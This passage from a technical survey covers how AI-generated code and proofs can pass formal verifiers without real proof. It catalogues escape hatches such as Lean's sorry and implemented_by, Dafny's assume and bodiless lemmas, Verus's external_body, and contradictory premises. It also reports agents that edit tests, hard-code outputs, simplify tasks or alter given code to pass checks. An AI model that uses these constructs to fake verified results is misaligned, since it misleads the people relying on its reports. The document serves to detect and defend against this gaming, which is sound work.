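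By this standard, a specification is strong only if it permits exactly one output for each input, but some tasks don't need that. If `Sort` arranged customer records by age, customers of the same age could appear in any order, and a specification that allowed this would be complete but would fail the check. A narrowed precondition causes the opposite error. With `requires |a| == 1`, the full postcondition still determines the output, so the check passes. The program that returns its input unchanged does expose the narrowed precondition.

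### SpecGuard

The description of a coding task can also contradict its tests, so that no program satisfies both. Agents given such a task commonly edit the tests or hard-code the expected outputs instead of reporting the conflict. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) shows a case in which a corrupted test led an agent to delete a security defence that the task required it to preserve. The paper's tool tries to prove such a conflict before any agent starts work.

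SpecGuard gives the job to three model-driven agents:

1. One reads the description and the code base, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as an executable function in Lean.
2. Another translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to repair or judge them.
3. The last writes a connector that matches each test scenario to the inputs of the function.

Lean then computes what the function returns in each scenario and compares it with what the test requires. If they differ, the kernel checks a proof that no implementation can satisfy both formalisations. Suppose the description of `Sort` specifies a sorted copy, but a test expects `[1, 2]` for the input `[2, 1, 1]`. The function returns `[1, 1, 2]`, so Lean can certify the conflict. A test that checked only whether the output was ordered would not conflict with the description, so SpecGuard doesn't expose weak tests.

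Biyani and Dvijotham took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. Across four models, SpecGuard certified between 47.0% and 51.1% of the conflicts. The highest detection rate, which also counts conflicts found by running the Lean function without a complete proof, was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5.

| With GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
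|---|---|---|
| Conflict detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise SpecGuard's much lower miss rate, which comes from returning "inconclusive" on conflicted tasks that the judge cleared, not from finding more conflicts. An "inconclusive" result is useful if someone acts on it. Holding back inconclusive tasks as well would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. The other advantage is that a certificate can be checked without trusting the model that made it.

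The kernel, however, checks a statement about two translations, either of which may be wrong. In a manual audit of 60 certified cases, 52 formalisations were faithful, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. Of 99 incorrect verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham traced to a cause, 69% came from the connector and none from Lean's proof checking. Of 22 conflicts that arose naturally in GitHub projects, SpecGuard reported 9, 8 with certificates, and was inconclusive on 12.

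### Exact specifications of the wrong program

Suppose a user wants numbers sorted in ascending order, but the specification requires the output to be the input rearranged in descending order. Each input has exactly one permitted output, no trivial program verifies, and the proof uses every line of the code. The specification passes every test that uses only the code and the specification itself, because neither shows which order the user wanted.

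A model that writes both the code and the specification can pass the equivalence check by simplifying the task. Zeng and colleagues gave models newly generated problems, and GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching pairs, 2.65% within four attempts. Many of those pairs were a simplified program and an exact specification of it, and did not do what the problem asked. The benchmark therefore also has a model translate the specification back into English, which another language model compared with the original request in the experiments.

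Other tests compare a generated specification with a trusted one. *VerusEval* (2026) does this for Verus where a reference specification exists. It describes a generated contract that requires the returned list to have the minimum length but doesn't require it to be one of the permitted lists. The comparison is unreliable if the reference is faulty, and the audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* found many faulty references.

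## Constructs that make a verifier accept a claim without proof

The tests for weak specifications depend on the verifier having proved what it accepted. But every major verifier has documented ways to accept a claim without proof. With one of these, `Sort` can keep its full postcondition, pass verification without errors and still return its input unchanged.

A verification result has the form "from assumptions A, program C meets specification S, according to checker K". Most escape hatches move a claim into A, so the tool uses it as a premise instead of proving it. Others stop K from checking part of the file, or make the computer run a different program from the C in the proof.

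### Unfinished proofs and `sorryAx`

In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet. Suppose `sort` always returns an empty list, and `sort_ordered` is a genuine proof that its output is ordered:

```lean
theorem sort_perm (a : List Int) : (sort a).Perm a := sorry

theorem sort_spec (a : List Int) :
    (sort a).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort a).Perm a :=
  ⟨sort_ordered a, sort_perm a⟩
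```

The kernel still needs a term to check, so the elaborator builds one from an axiom in Lean's core library, which in simplified form reads:

```lean
axiom sorryAx (α : Sort u) : α
```

`Sort u` ranges over all types and is unrelated to sorting. The axiom provides a term of any type α. Statements are types in Lean, so applying `sorryAx` to any statement, true or false, gives a proof of it. The kernel is correct to accept `sort_perm`, because it does follow from `sorryAx`.

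Lean also uses the `sorryAx` axiom to fill the gap when a proof is incomplete or a tactic fails, so that it can continue checking the file. It reports an error in those cases and a warning for an explicit `sorry`. The warning appears at `sort_perm`, which contains the `sorry`, and not at `sort_spec`, which only uses `sort_perm`. According to the Lean manual, a theorem gets its double tick even if something it depends on uses `sorry`. But the axiom stays in the finished proof, so a list of the axioms behind `sort_spec` includes `sorryAx`.

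Rocq's `Admitted` adds the unproved statement as an axiom under the theorem's name. Isabelle's `sorry` creates the theorem through an *oracle*, a mechanism that bypasses the kernel's inference rules. Isabelle tags every theorem that depends on the oracle, and its batch builds reject `sorry` unless the user enables the `quick_and_dirty` option.

Verus and F*, which both send proof obligations to a solver, have `admit()`. It amounts to assuming `false`, so the solver can prove all remaining obligations on that path. These tools do not normally produce a proof that someone could inspect, so the only trace of `admit()` is in the source.

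### `Sort` with an assumed postcondition

Dafny's `assume` makes a formula a premise of everything that remains to be proved after it. Here is a version of `Sort` that does not sort:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
{
  b := a;
  assume {:axiom} Sorted(b);
}
```

Moving the postcondition back through the body gives:

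```
at the end of the body:   Sorted(b) && multiset(b) == multiset(a)
before  assume ...:       Sorted(b) ==>
                            Sorted(b) && multiset(b) == multiset(a)
before  b := a:           Sorted(a) ==>
                            Sorted(a) && multiset(a) == multiset(a)
```

The last formula is true for every `a`, so Dafny reports no errors. It has proved that `b` is a rearrangement of `a`, but only assumed that `b` is sorted. Given `[2, 1, 1]`, the compiled program returns it unchanged. The equivalence check doesn't detect the problem because it uses only the postcondition of `Sort`, not the body.

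Dafny warns about an assumption and won't compile the method containing it unless the assumption is marked `{:axiom}`. According to the Dafny manual, this attribute indicates that the user takes responsibility for the truth of the assumed formula. If a model adds the attribute and nobody reads the code, the warning disappears even though no person has taken that responsibility.

Dafny's closing summary does not mention such assumptions either. A bug report by Rustan Leino, Dafny's original designer, gives an example from version 4.4.0. In Dafny, `y :| P` sets `y` to some value that satisfies P, once Dafny has proved that one exists, and adding `assume` skips that proof. Leino's program set `y` to 2 and printed it, then used the `assume` form to set `y` to 3 and printed it again. Dafny's summary was "1 verified, 0 errors", with no mention of the assumption, and the program printed 2 both times.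 The assumption was true, since the number 3 exists, but the compiler had produced no code for the second assignment.

A safer alternative is `expect`, which the verifier treats like `assume` but the compiler turns into a run-time check. Using it here would require removing `ghost` from `Sorted`, because the program must be able to evaluate it. `Sort` would then halt on `[2, 1, 1]` instead of returning an unsorted result. An `assert P` placed after `expect P` proves nothing, because the verifier already assumes `P`.

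### Assumptions without the word `assume`

A lemma without a body has the same effect in Dafny:

```dafny
lemma AlwaysSorted(s: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(s)
```

`Sort` can call the lemma `AlwaysSorted(b)` instead of assuming `Sorted(b)`, which leaves nothing suspicious in its own body. The verifier accepts the lemma because it has no body to check. The compiler reports the missing body unless the lemma has the `{:axiom}` attribute, but someone who runs only the verifier won't see that report.

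Loops can also lack a body. Suppose the outer loop of the honest insertion sort keeps its condition and its three invariants but loses its body, including the braces. Dafny then skips the check that each pass preserves the invariants and that the loop ends. After the loop, it assumes that the invariants hold and that `n` has reached the length of `a`, which is enough to prove the full postcondition. The verifier therefore accepts a sorting routine that contains no sorting code, though the compiler again rejects it. This feature lets a programmer check that the invariants are strong enough before writing the loop body.

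These constructs complicate benchmark rules. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) removed the assertions and invariants from 782 Dafny programs and asked models to put them back. A solution counted if it verified, preserved every precondition and postcondition, and did not use `{:verify false}` or `assume false`. Taken literally, that rule permits `assume Sorted(b)`, which is enough to make the false `Sort` verify.

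In SPARK, `pragma Assume` makes the verifier, GNATprove, accept a formula without proof. *Pragma Assume*, in GCC's manual for its Ada compiler, describes it as meant for facts about the external environment, such as a certain integer type having at least 64 bits. Depending on a compiler setting, the program either checks the formula at run time or ignores it. GNATprove can warn about an assumption that is always false, according to AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, but that warning would not catch `Sorted(b)`, which is true for some inputs.

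### `Sort` with an unchecked body

In Verus, the attribute `external_body` makes the verifier read a function's specification and ignore its body:

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn sort(a: &Vec<i64>) -> (b: Vec<i64>)
    ensures
        forall|i: int, j: int|
            0 <= i < j < b@.len() ==> b@[i] <= b@[j],
        b@.to_multiset() == a@.to_multiset(),
{
    Vec::new()
}
```

The `@` sign turns a vector into the mathematical sequence of its elements. The function returns an empty vector, and Verus reports no errors because it generates no verification condition from the body. Every caller may then rely on both halves of the postcondition.

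Removing the attribute makes Verus check the body and reject it, but that would not prove the code wrong. Verus' example of `external_body` is a correct Fibonacci function that would also fail verification without the attribute, because its loop has no invariants.

Verus has a similarly named attribute, `external`, which makes it ignore a function. Verus' *Attributes* explains that Verus then reports an error if verified code refers to that function, so for an ordinary function the attribute adds no assumption by itself. Developers usually avoid the error by calling the `external` function from an `external_body` one. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* notes that this indirectly introduces assumptions about the `external` function.

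Dafny has two attributes that make it accept a method without proving that its body meets its postcondition. `{:axiom}` skips only that proof, and Dafny still checks that the specification and body are well formed. `{:verify false}` skips those checks as well, and the Dafny manual discourages its use. Prusti, a verifier for Rust, uses the attribute `#[trusted]` for the same purpose. The example in Prusti's *Trusted functions* swaps two integers with bitwise XOR. Its specification is correct, but Prusti could not verify the body because it does not support XOR.

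### Wrong specifications for outside code

Sometimes there is no body to check, because another language or library supplies it. In Dafny, `{:extern}` marks such a method, and callers rely on whatever specification the programmer gives it. Writing a false one is easy. The manual uses this example, in which `nat` is the type of non-negative integers:

```dafny
method {:extern} Random(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
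  ensures r < n
```

Under its specification, `Random(0)` must return a non-negative integer below zero. No such number exists, so Dafny can prove anything after the call. According to the manual, the method needs the precondition `n != 0`. The manual also suggests a wrapper that calls `Random` and uses `expect` to check the result at run time.

Two other common mistakes are omissions in the specification. A Dafny method's `modifies` clause must list the objects the method may change. If an external method sorts an array in place but has no such clause, Dafny can prove that the call leaves the array unchanged. Dafny also treats every function as deterministic, so if someone declares the computer's clock as an external function `Now()`, Dafny can prove `Now() == Now()`, even though two readings may differ.

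Verus's *assume_specification* directive attaches an unproved specification to an existing function. The directive can be in a different module, or even a different package, from the function. Verus also accepts specifications for external *traits*, which are Rust interfaces that many types can implement. It assumes that every implementation of the trait satisfies the specification, including future implementations in unverified packages, which it cannot check.

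### Disabled checks

Some switches turn off a check for a whole file or project. Dafny's `--no-verify` option compiles a program without verification. Lean's `debug.skipKernelTC` option skips the kernel's check. The Lean manual gives it as an example of code that clearly serves only to circumvent the system.

Dafny's `{:only}` attribute is a less obvious example. A programmer working on one lemma can mark it `{:only}`, and Dafny then skips verification of every other declaration in the file. On a single assertion, the attribute turns the method's other assertions into assumptions and leaves the postconditions unchecked, so adding `assert {:only} true;` to `Sort` would make any body pass. Dafny always warns about `{:only}` because the attribute is meant to be temporary.

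Rocq lets users disable individual rules of its logic. Its *positivity check* rejects data types that refer to themselves in ways that could produce a contradiction, and its *universe check* prevents a type of all types from containing itself. A third check ensures that recursive functions end. If any one of these checks is disabled, a user can prove a false statement without declaring an axiom. However, Rocq records which definitions escaped a check and lists them when the user asks what a theorem depends on. Verus also lets users disable termination checking, but Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes the check for executable code as a lint, an aid to finding mistakes that gives no guarantee.

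AdaCore explains that SPARK users can justify or suppress individual messages because GNATprove may raise false alarms. A justified message records somebody's judgement that a check would pass, and its value depends on who made that judgement.

### Code that differs from what was proved

A proof in Lean is about a definition, but the compiled program need not run that definition. The attribute `implemented_by` replaces it with another Lean function, and `extern` replaces it with code from another language. Lean uses both for speed. Its logic defines natural numbers by counting up from zero, for example, while compiled programs use fast machine arithmetic. Lean does not check that the replacement gives the same results:

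```lean
def wrongSort (_ : List Int) : List Int := []

@[implemented_by wrongSort]
def sort (a : List Int) : List Int := a.mergeSort
```

Every theorem about `sort` is now a theorem about merge sort, and the full specification can be proved without gaps, but the compiled program still returns an empty list. Listing the proof's axioms shows nothing unusual because the proof is complete.

The mismatch can get into the logic through `native_decide`. Lean can settle some statements by running a procedure that returns either a proof or a refutation. With the ordinary `decide` tactic, Lean's logic evaluates this procedure step by step, which is slow for large calculations. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the procedure, runs it as machine code and accepts the answer through an axiom. Given the definitions above, this succeeds:

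```lean
theorem bad : sort [2, 1, 1] = [] := by native_decide
```

An ordinary proof can show that `sort [2, 1, 1]` equals `[1, 1, 2]`, so the two theorems contradict each other. Native evaluation thus adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with the equivalence of every replacement made through `implemented_by` or `extern`. According to the Lean manual, these proofs list the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`, and external checkers can't recheck them because they have no access to the compiler.

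Not every use of native evaluation is suspicious. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers, uses it internally, and the manual regards this use as generally trustworthy because it relies on fixed, vetted code. The danger arises when an author uses native evaluation directly and also controls what the compiled code does.

### What each tool shows

Dafny, Verus, F* and SPARK normally leave no finished proof for a reader to inspect. In the table, "source only" means somebody has to look for the construct in the code.

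| Tool | Construct | What the tool skips | Does it warn? | Trace in the finished proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | `sorry` | The proof | Yes, but only where `sorry` occurs | `sorryAx` |
| Lean | `axiom` | The proof | No | The axiom's name |
| Lean | `native_decide` | Evaluation by the kernel | No | `Lean.trustCompiler` |
| Lean | `implemented_by`, `extern` | Comparison of the running code with the definition | No | None, unless the proof uses native evaluation |
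| Lean | `debug.skipKernelTC` | The kernel's check | No | None |
| Rocq | `Admitted`, `Axiom` | The proof | No | The statement's name |
| Rocq | Switches for termination, positivity and universes | The chosen rule | No | The definitions that escaped the check |
| Isabelle | `sorry` | The proof | Batch builds reject it by default | An oracle tag |
| F* | `admit`, `assume` | The remaining proof, or one formula | Only with the option `--report_assumes` | Source only |
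| Dafny | `assume` | The proof of one formula | Yes, unless marked `{:axiom}` | Source only |
| Dafny | Lemma without a body | The proof | The compiler objects, unless marked `{:axiom}` | Source only |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | Every check on the declaration | No | Source only |
| Dafny | `{:extern}` without a body | The check that outside code meets its specification | No | Source only |
| Dafny | `{:only}` | Checks on everything else in the file or method | Always | Source only |
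| Verus | `assume`, `admit` | One formula, or the remaining proof | Not by default, but `--no-cheating` flags `assume` | Source only |
| Verus | `external_body`, `assume_specification` | The function's body | Not by default | Source only |
| SPARK | `pragma Assume` | The proof of one formula | It can, if the formula is always false | Source only |

The `dafny audit` command reports most of the Dafny constructs above, as well as loops without bodies and methods that may run forever. But it exits with code 0, which normally signals success, even when it finds something, so an automated pipeline that checks only the exit code will miss the findings.

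### When an assumption is legitimate

Little verification would be possible without these constructs. With `sorry`, a user can check that two lemmas together imply `sort_spec` before spending time proving either one. The Dafny manual likewise describes `assume` as a placeholder that the user later changes to `assert`. Other uses are permanent, because a verifier for Rust can't prove how a processor behaves or what a C library does, and a verified program must call outside code even to print its result.

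A placeholder is harmless while everyone knows that the work is unfinished. In code that somebody presents as verified, an assumption is legitimate if it meets three conditions:

- It is stated, as a formula that a reader can find and understand without reading the proof.
- It lies at a boundary, so it concerns hardware, a foreign library or something else that the verifier can't examine.
- Someone other than the author of the proof has reviewed it.

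Verus assumes a specification of two short lines for the `swap` function in Rust's standard library, under which each variable ends up with the other's old value. This assumption is acceptable because the function lies outside the verified code and a reviewer can compare the lines with Rust's documentation in a minute. seL4's published list of assembly code and hardware assumptions is acceptable for the same reasons. `assume Sorted(b)` is not, since `b` comes from the very code that the proof is supposed to cover. Assuming the specification of the Fibonacci function is also not acceptable, even though the function is correct, because Verus could have checked it if somebody had written the invariants. Prusti's XOR example is a harder case. The code is ordinary Rust and is left unverified only because the tool can't handle it, so the reviewer has to read the body as well as the specification.

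A model could try to satisfy the second condition artificially by moving its sorting code into a Python file, marking the Dafny method `{:extern}`, and describing the result as a call to a foreign library. Whoever sets the task should therefore define the boundary beforehand, and any outside code the model writes should count as unverified.

Reviewers can also miss an error if they check only whether the specification sounds reasonable. Both clauses on the false `sort` in Verus are what a sorting routine should guarantee, but the mistake is in the body, which Verus never checked. *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification*, part of the documentation for the embedded-systems tool chain HAMR, notes that only testing exercises the parts marked `external_body`, such as logging helpers and the layer that connects to foreign code. A single test with a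 non-empty input would have exposed the false `sort`.

Dafny's audit command can help keep an approved list of assumptions up to date. With the `--compare-report` option, it compares its findings with a saved report and fails if they differ. A team can review the report once, save it, and have a person look at the code whenever the comparison fails. This works only if the model can't edit the saved report.

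## Filters that reject forbidden constructs in the source

Most escape hatches leave a visible mark in the source, such as `sorry` or `external_body`. An obvious defence is to scan the generated code for these marks, before or while the verifier runs, and reject any code that contains them. These filters take little compute because they don't prove anything. They differ in how much of the code's structure they consider, which affects both which escape hatches they miss and how much legitimate code they reject.

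### Banned words

The simplest filter searches the source for forbidden words. An early form is the ban that Loughridge and colleagues set on `{:verify false}` and `assume false` for DafnyBench in 2024. Their appendix shows why a benchmark needs such a rule. Dafny reports "3 verified, 0 errors" for a binary search with its two loop invariants, and two errors without them. If the model leaves out the invariants but starts the body with `assume false`, Dafny again reports "3 verified, 0 errors".

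Whoever writes the list has to decide how general each entry should be. An entry for `assume false` misses `assume` statements with other formulas. Banning the word `assume` catches those too, but it also rejects a correct program that contains the comment "we assume nothing about `a`". Generated code can also hide a forbidden construct from a text search.

Longer lists don't remove these problems. In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Hatfield (2026) described testing models on 297 formalised conjectures, all supposedly unsolved. His pipeline banned 19 words, including `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`, treated every warning as an error, and listed the axioms behind each proof. It accepted one proof, which Gemini 3 Flash had found in 178 seconds. Another user then pointed out that the theorem was an easy bound already in the literature, wrongly labelled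 as open. No filter could have caught this error, because the proof was genuine. Other users warned that some Lean code can pass all of these checks and appear to prove a theorem without proving it. They recommended Comparator, a tool that compares statements and rechecks the finished proof, and Hatfield agreed that his first version was not "zero-trust".

### Searching the syntax tree

A stronger filter first parses the code into a *syntax tree*, in which each statement, attribute and declaration is a node with a known type. The filter then looks for node types instead of words. Comments don't appear as code in the tree, and text inside a string is treated as data, so neither causes a false alarm. One entry for "assume statement" covers every assumed formula. The tree also exposes constructs that have no keyword. For example, Dafny accepts the lemma `AlwaysSorted` because it has no body.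 The lemma contains no suspicious word, but the tree shows that its body is missing.

The filter's parser has to agree with the verifier's, or the two tools are checking different programs. Keeping the parsers in agreement takes maintenance. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) used a single release of Verus for all its experiments because the syntax that Verus accepts changes between releases.

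A verifier's own report avoids the mismatch, as with Dafny's audit command, which works on the program after Dafny has parsed it and matched each name to its declaration. But the command produces a report for a human reader and rejects nothing by default, so a pipeline has to read the report or compare it with an approved one. Verus' `--no-cheating` option is closer to a filter because it flags assumptions during the ordinary verification run.

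### A false alarm at the boundary

Both kinds of search reject some code that is perfectly legitimate. Suppose a Verus program sorts temperature readings, and a C library supplies them. The person who set the task wrote this:

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn read_sensor() -> (t: i64)
    ensures -2048 <= t <= 2047,
{
    unsafe { sensor_read() }
}
```

Verus can't examine the C library, but a reviewer can compare the range with the sensor's data sheet. The assumption is legitimate because it is stated, lies at a boundary and has been reviewed. But a filter that bans `external_body` would reject every solution to this task, including a correct sorting routine that doesn't change `read_sensor`.

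The remedy is to compare the solution with the original task and reject only the forbidden constructs that the model added. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026), which describes a method for generating Verus training data, includes an early version of this check. One of its three anti-cheating policies is "no extra assumptions", and the other two are to keep the specification compatible and to avoid infinite loops.

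Strelbytska and colleagues translated designs written in TLA+, a formal language for distributed systems, into Verus and had agents prove properties of them. They started from lynette, a comparison tool from the AutoVerus project. The tool parses the task and the solution, strips out the proof annotations, and requires the function signatures, specifications and executable code to be identical. The model may add proof or specification items but may not delete anything.

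Lynette deliberately leaves proof bodies unchecked so that an agent can prove a lemma in any way. A proof that consists only of `admit()` therefore passes. Strelbytska and colleagues added a check that rejects any trust marker present in the solution but absent from the task. The check ignores comments and covers `admit`, `assume`, `external_body` and `axiom`, which makes Verus accept a lemma without proof.

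Under this rule `read_sensor` passes, because its marker was already in the task, and the same marker on `sort` does not.

The new-marker rule works only if the starting file contains no markers. Many benchmarks put a placeholder where the proof should go, such as `assume(false)` in the Verus tasks of Bursuc and colleagues. If someone applied the rule to such a task, a model could pass by returning the file unchanged, because Verus would accept it and the filter would find no new markers. The tasks in *TLA-Verus* instead end with an empty proof that Verus rejects with exactly one error, so an unchanged file fails.

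The filter also has to compare individual declarations. If it checked only whether a kind of marker occurs somewhere in the task, the annotation on `read_sensor` would permit any number of other markers of that kind.

The filter still raises some false alarms. If the user also wants `Sort` to write to a log, and nobody has specified the logging function, a legitimate solution may need a new `external_body`. The filter can't distinguish this from cheating, because that depends on whether the function is really outside the verified code and whether anyone has reviewed its specification. A sensible pipeline would send this case to a person.

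### Templates with marked blocks

Comparing markers does not by itself protect the rest of the file. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model was supposed to add only loop invariants to a program that rearranges an array. The program starts a counter with `b := a+1`, which makes the correct invariant awkward because `b` can begin one past the end of the range. The model changed the line to `b := a` so that a simpler invariant would work. It used no escape hatch and did not change the specification, so DafnyBench's rule, as stated, would have allowed the edit. The system in *DafnyPro* catches it by comparing the code before and after the model's changes.

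A template prevents such changes instead of detecting them. The model supplies only the text for marked blocks, and the evaluation script inserts that text into its own copy of the file. In *TLA-Verus*'s model comparison, the model returns the body of one proof function, and the script reattaches everything else.

Bursuc and colleagues used a template with more room. Each of their task files has tagged sections. The model cannot alter the definitions at the top or the specification, but it can fill in the code, the proofs, and a section for helper functions and lemmas. It returns a list with exactly one piece of text for each blank, and the script then does the following:

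1. It inserts the pieces into the original task file.
2. It searches the pieces for patterns that bypass verification.
3. It runs Dafny, Verus or Lean on the completed file.

The output counts as a success only if it passes both the search and the verifier. Otherwise the model receives the error messages from both and tries again, with up to five attempts on most tasks and ten on the hardest set.

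The paper gives `assume(false)` and `sorry` as examples of what the search rejects. It describes the other patterns as known bypasses and as cheating strategies that came up during the experiments. The prompts are more specific about what a model must not use:

| Language | Constructs that the prompt forbids or tells the model to avoid |
|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}` |
| Verus | `assume`, `unimplemented!()` |
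| Lean | `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `unsafe`, `Unchecked.cast`, `@[extern]` |

The Dafny and Verus prompts also forbid "other verification shortcuts". The Lean prompt lets a model use `sorry` in early attempts, to get feedback on the rest of the proof, as long as the final version has none. A model can ignore its prompt, so the search has to enforce these rules. Outsiders can't easily check how well it does so, because some scripts in the project's public repository are described there as stripped-down versions of the originals.

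Bursuc and colleagues also anticipated that a model might disable the specification by what it wrote in the surrounding blocks, and they report that this did not happen. They ran 55,397 experiments but don't say how many outputs the search rejected, so their results don't show how often models tried to cheat. Their manual inspection found no cheating that the checks had missed, but it covered at most 125 outputs across 25 combinations of language and data source. If one in a hundred of the outputs counted as successes had cheated, a random sample of that size would still have had more than a one-in-four chance of containing none of them.

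Agents that work on whole projects edit files directly, so they need a different arrangement. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 multi-module Lean projects and marks the regions that an agent may change. When the agent finishes, the grader inserts only the text from those regions into a fresh copy of the project, discarding any other changes the agent made to files or settings.

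The text inside the regions can still contain a shortcut, so Ye and colleagues also reject proofs that depend on axioms outside an approved list. A rule-based detector and a language model also check whether any declarations the agent added make proofs trivial or make the running code differ from the code in the proof.

### A miss through an imported file

All of these filters examine the text that the model wrote, but a proof can depend on text that somebody else wrote. Suppose a Lean project already has a file named `Sorting/Basic.lean`, in which a programmer defined `sort` and put `sorry` in place of a proof of `sort_perm`, the lemma that the output is a rearrangement of the input. The user asks a model to prove the full specification. The model writes a genuine proof of `sort_ordered` and finishes like this:

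```lean
import Sorting.Basic

theorem sort_spec (a : List Int) :
    (sort a).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort a).Perm a :=
  ⟨sort_ordered a, sort_perm a⟩
```

The model's file contains no forbidden word or node, adds no trust marker, and fits any template that permits existing lemmas. Lean reports the `sorry` warning for `Basic.lean`, so treating warnings in the model's file as errors doesn't catch it. Yet half of the specification is unproved, and `sort_spec` is false if the programmer's `sort` drops duplicates. The model may not have intended to cheat, since using existing lemmas is normal practice.

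Some Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark use `sorry` in definitions in the fixed part of the file. Bursuc and colleagues count 49 such definitions in a set of 62 tasks on large-number arithmetic. A filter that searches the whole file for `sorry` would reject every solution to an affected task. Searching only the model's text avoids this but doesn't reveal that the task's definitions are incomplete.

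Scanning every file in the project would find the `sorry` behind `sort_perm`, but it would also find every other unfinished lemma, including those unrelated to sorting. In Verus, the assumption may even be in a separate package. The table compares the filters on the cases so far, assuming the template comes with a syntax-tree search of the model's blocks.

| Filter | "assume" in a comment | Boundary annotation from the task | `assume` in the model's code | Changed line in the given program | Unproved lemma in an imported file |
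|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned words | False alarm | False alarm | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Syntax tree | No alarm | False alarm | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| New markers only | No alarm | No alarm | Caught | Missed, unless combined with a tool like lynette | Missed |
| Template | No alarm | No alarm | Caught | Cannot happen | Missed |

### What a clean result establishes

A source filter that finds nothing shows only that its parser detected none of the listed constructs in the text it examined. Using a template also ensures that the given parts of the file are unchanged. Even then, the proof may rely on unproved assumptions.

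Small gaps in a filter matter more when a model gets many attempts. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* counts a task as solved if any one of up to 600 outputs passes, on the grounds that Verus never accepts an incorrect proof. The filter must never accept one either. If each output independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing both the verifier and the filter without a real proof, 600 outputs would include at least one false success about 45% of the time. When a model receives the filter's error messages between attempts, they also show it which constructs to avoid, and it may then write a real proof or use a shortcut that is not on the list.

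The filter must also run where the agent can't interfere with it. Strelbytska and colleagues point out that agents often have administrator rights, which would let them put an unchecked proof straight into the main version of the project. The researchers therefore ran the agent and the checking scripts under separate user accounts. Only the scripts' account can approve a proof, and it records each verdict in a signed log that the agent can read but not change.

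Even a perfectly enforced source filter can't replace an inspection of the finished proof, because the filter works on source text, while a theorem's assumptions depend on the lemmas its proof uses, directly or indirectly. In Lean and Rocq, the finished proof contains this information. Listing the axioms behind `sort_spec` would show `sorryAx`, no matter which file it came from or how the source was written. Unfinished lemmas that the proof doesn't use would not affect the list.

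Inspecting the finished proof can't replace the filter either. Lean's `implemented_by` attribute, which replaces the code that runs, normally leaves no trace in the proof, but a syntax-tree search finds it easily. Dafny and Verus normally produce no finished proof, so only the source can be checked, including every imported file.

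## Contradictory assumptions that make every goal provable

A source filter can search for `assume false`, but premises can amount to the same thing without containing either word. If the premises of a proof contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them. Logicians call this the *principle of explosion*, and its derivation takes four lines. Let P be any statement, and let Q be whatever one would like to prove:

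```
1.  P            assumed
2.  not P        assumed
3.  P or Q       from 1
4.  Q            from 3, because 2 rules out P
```

Any goal, even a false statement, follows from contradictory premises. In Lean, the tactic `exfalso` replaces the current goal with `False`, which the user then proves from the contradictory premises. Automatic solvers instead search for a counterexample, which would have to satisfy the premises. If the premises can never all hold, the solver finds no counterexample and accepts the goal, whatever it is.

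Here is what this does to `Sort`:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  requires |a| < 0
  ensures Sorted(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
{
  b := [9, 7];
}
```

The verification condition is that if `|a| < 0`, then `[9, 7]` is ordered and is a rearrangement of `a`. No sequence has a negative length, so the condition is true and Dafny accepts the method, as it would with any other body.

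Verified code can never call this `Sort`, because the caller would have to prove that the length of its argument is negative. That limits the damage in a larger verified program, but unverified code can still call the compiled method, and a stand-alone exercise has no caller. Putting `assume false` in the body is worse in this respect, because the precondition stays satisfiable and verified callers can rely on the postcondition.

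### Premises that conflict without looking false

Nobody would overlook `|a| < 0`. But suppose the author wants `Sort` to handle only sequences without duplicates, and writes this:

```dafny
  requires forall i, j ::
    0 <= i < |a| && 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[i] != a[j]
```

The line is missing the condition `i != j`. When `i` and `j` are equal, it requires `a[i]` to differ from itself, so only the empty sequence meets the precondition. The body `b := []` then satisfies the full postcondition, although Dafny may need a hint to prove it. With `requires |a| > 0` added, no input meets the precondition, so every body passes.

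Axioms can conflict even when each is reasonable by itself. Suppose a program uses a checksum function from an outside library, and the author describes it with two unproved lemmas:

```dafny
function {:extern} Checksum(s: seq<int>): int

lemma {:axiom} IgnoresOrder(s: seq<int>, t: seq<int>)
  requires multiset(s) == multiset(t)
  ensures Checksum(s) == Checksum(t)

lemma {:axiom} NoCollisions(s: seq<int>, t: seq<int>)
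  requires Checksum(s) == Checksum(t)
  ensures s == t
```

Some checksums simply add up the numbers, so they do ignore order. For a good cryptographic hash, programmers routinely assume that different inputs give different values. But no function can have both properties. Since `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]` are rearrangements of each other, `IgnoresOrder` gives them the same checksum, and `NoCollisions` then makes them equal, so 1 equals 2. A false `Sort` can use this:

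```dafny
{
  b := a;
  IgnoresOrder([1, 2], [2, 1]);
  NoCollisions([1, 2], [2, 1]);
  assert [1, 2][0] == [2, 1][0];
}
```

The assertion is a hint that exposes the contradiction, from which both halves of the postcondition follow. A reviewer who read the two lemmas separately could easily approve both.

A single library contract can also promise too much, as with the external method `Random`, whose specification fails only for the input 0. Here is a similar mistake in Lean, about a function that returns the largest element of a list:

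```lean
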